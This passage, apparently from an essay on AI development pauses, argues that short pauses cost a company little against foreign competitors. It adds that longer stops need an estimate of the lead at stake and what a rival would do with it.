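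Foreign developers are harder to include in a pause. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which could spread warnings but could not make anyone stop. A one-week pause puts a company at most about a week further behind, so foreign competition is a weak argument against it. A stop of several months could set it back much further. That setback should be counted, but people who cite it should estimate how large the lead is and what the rival would do with it.
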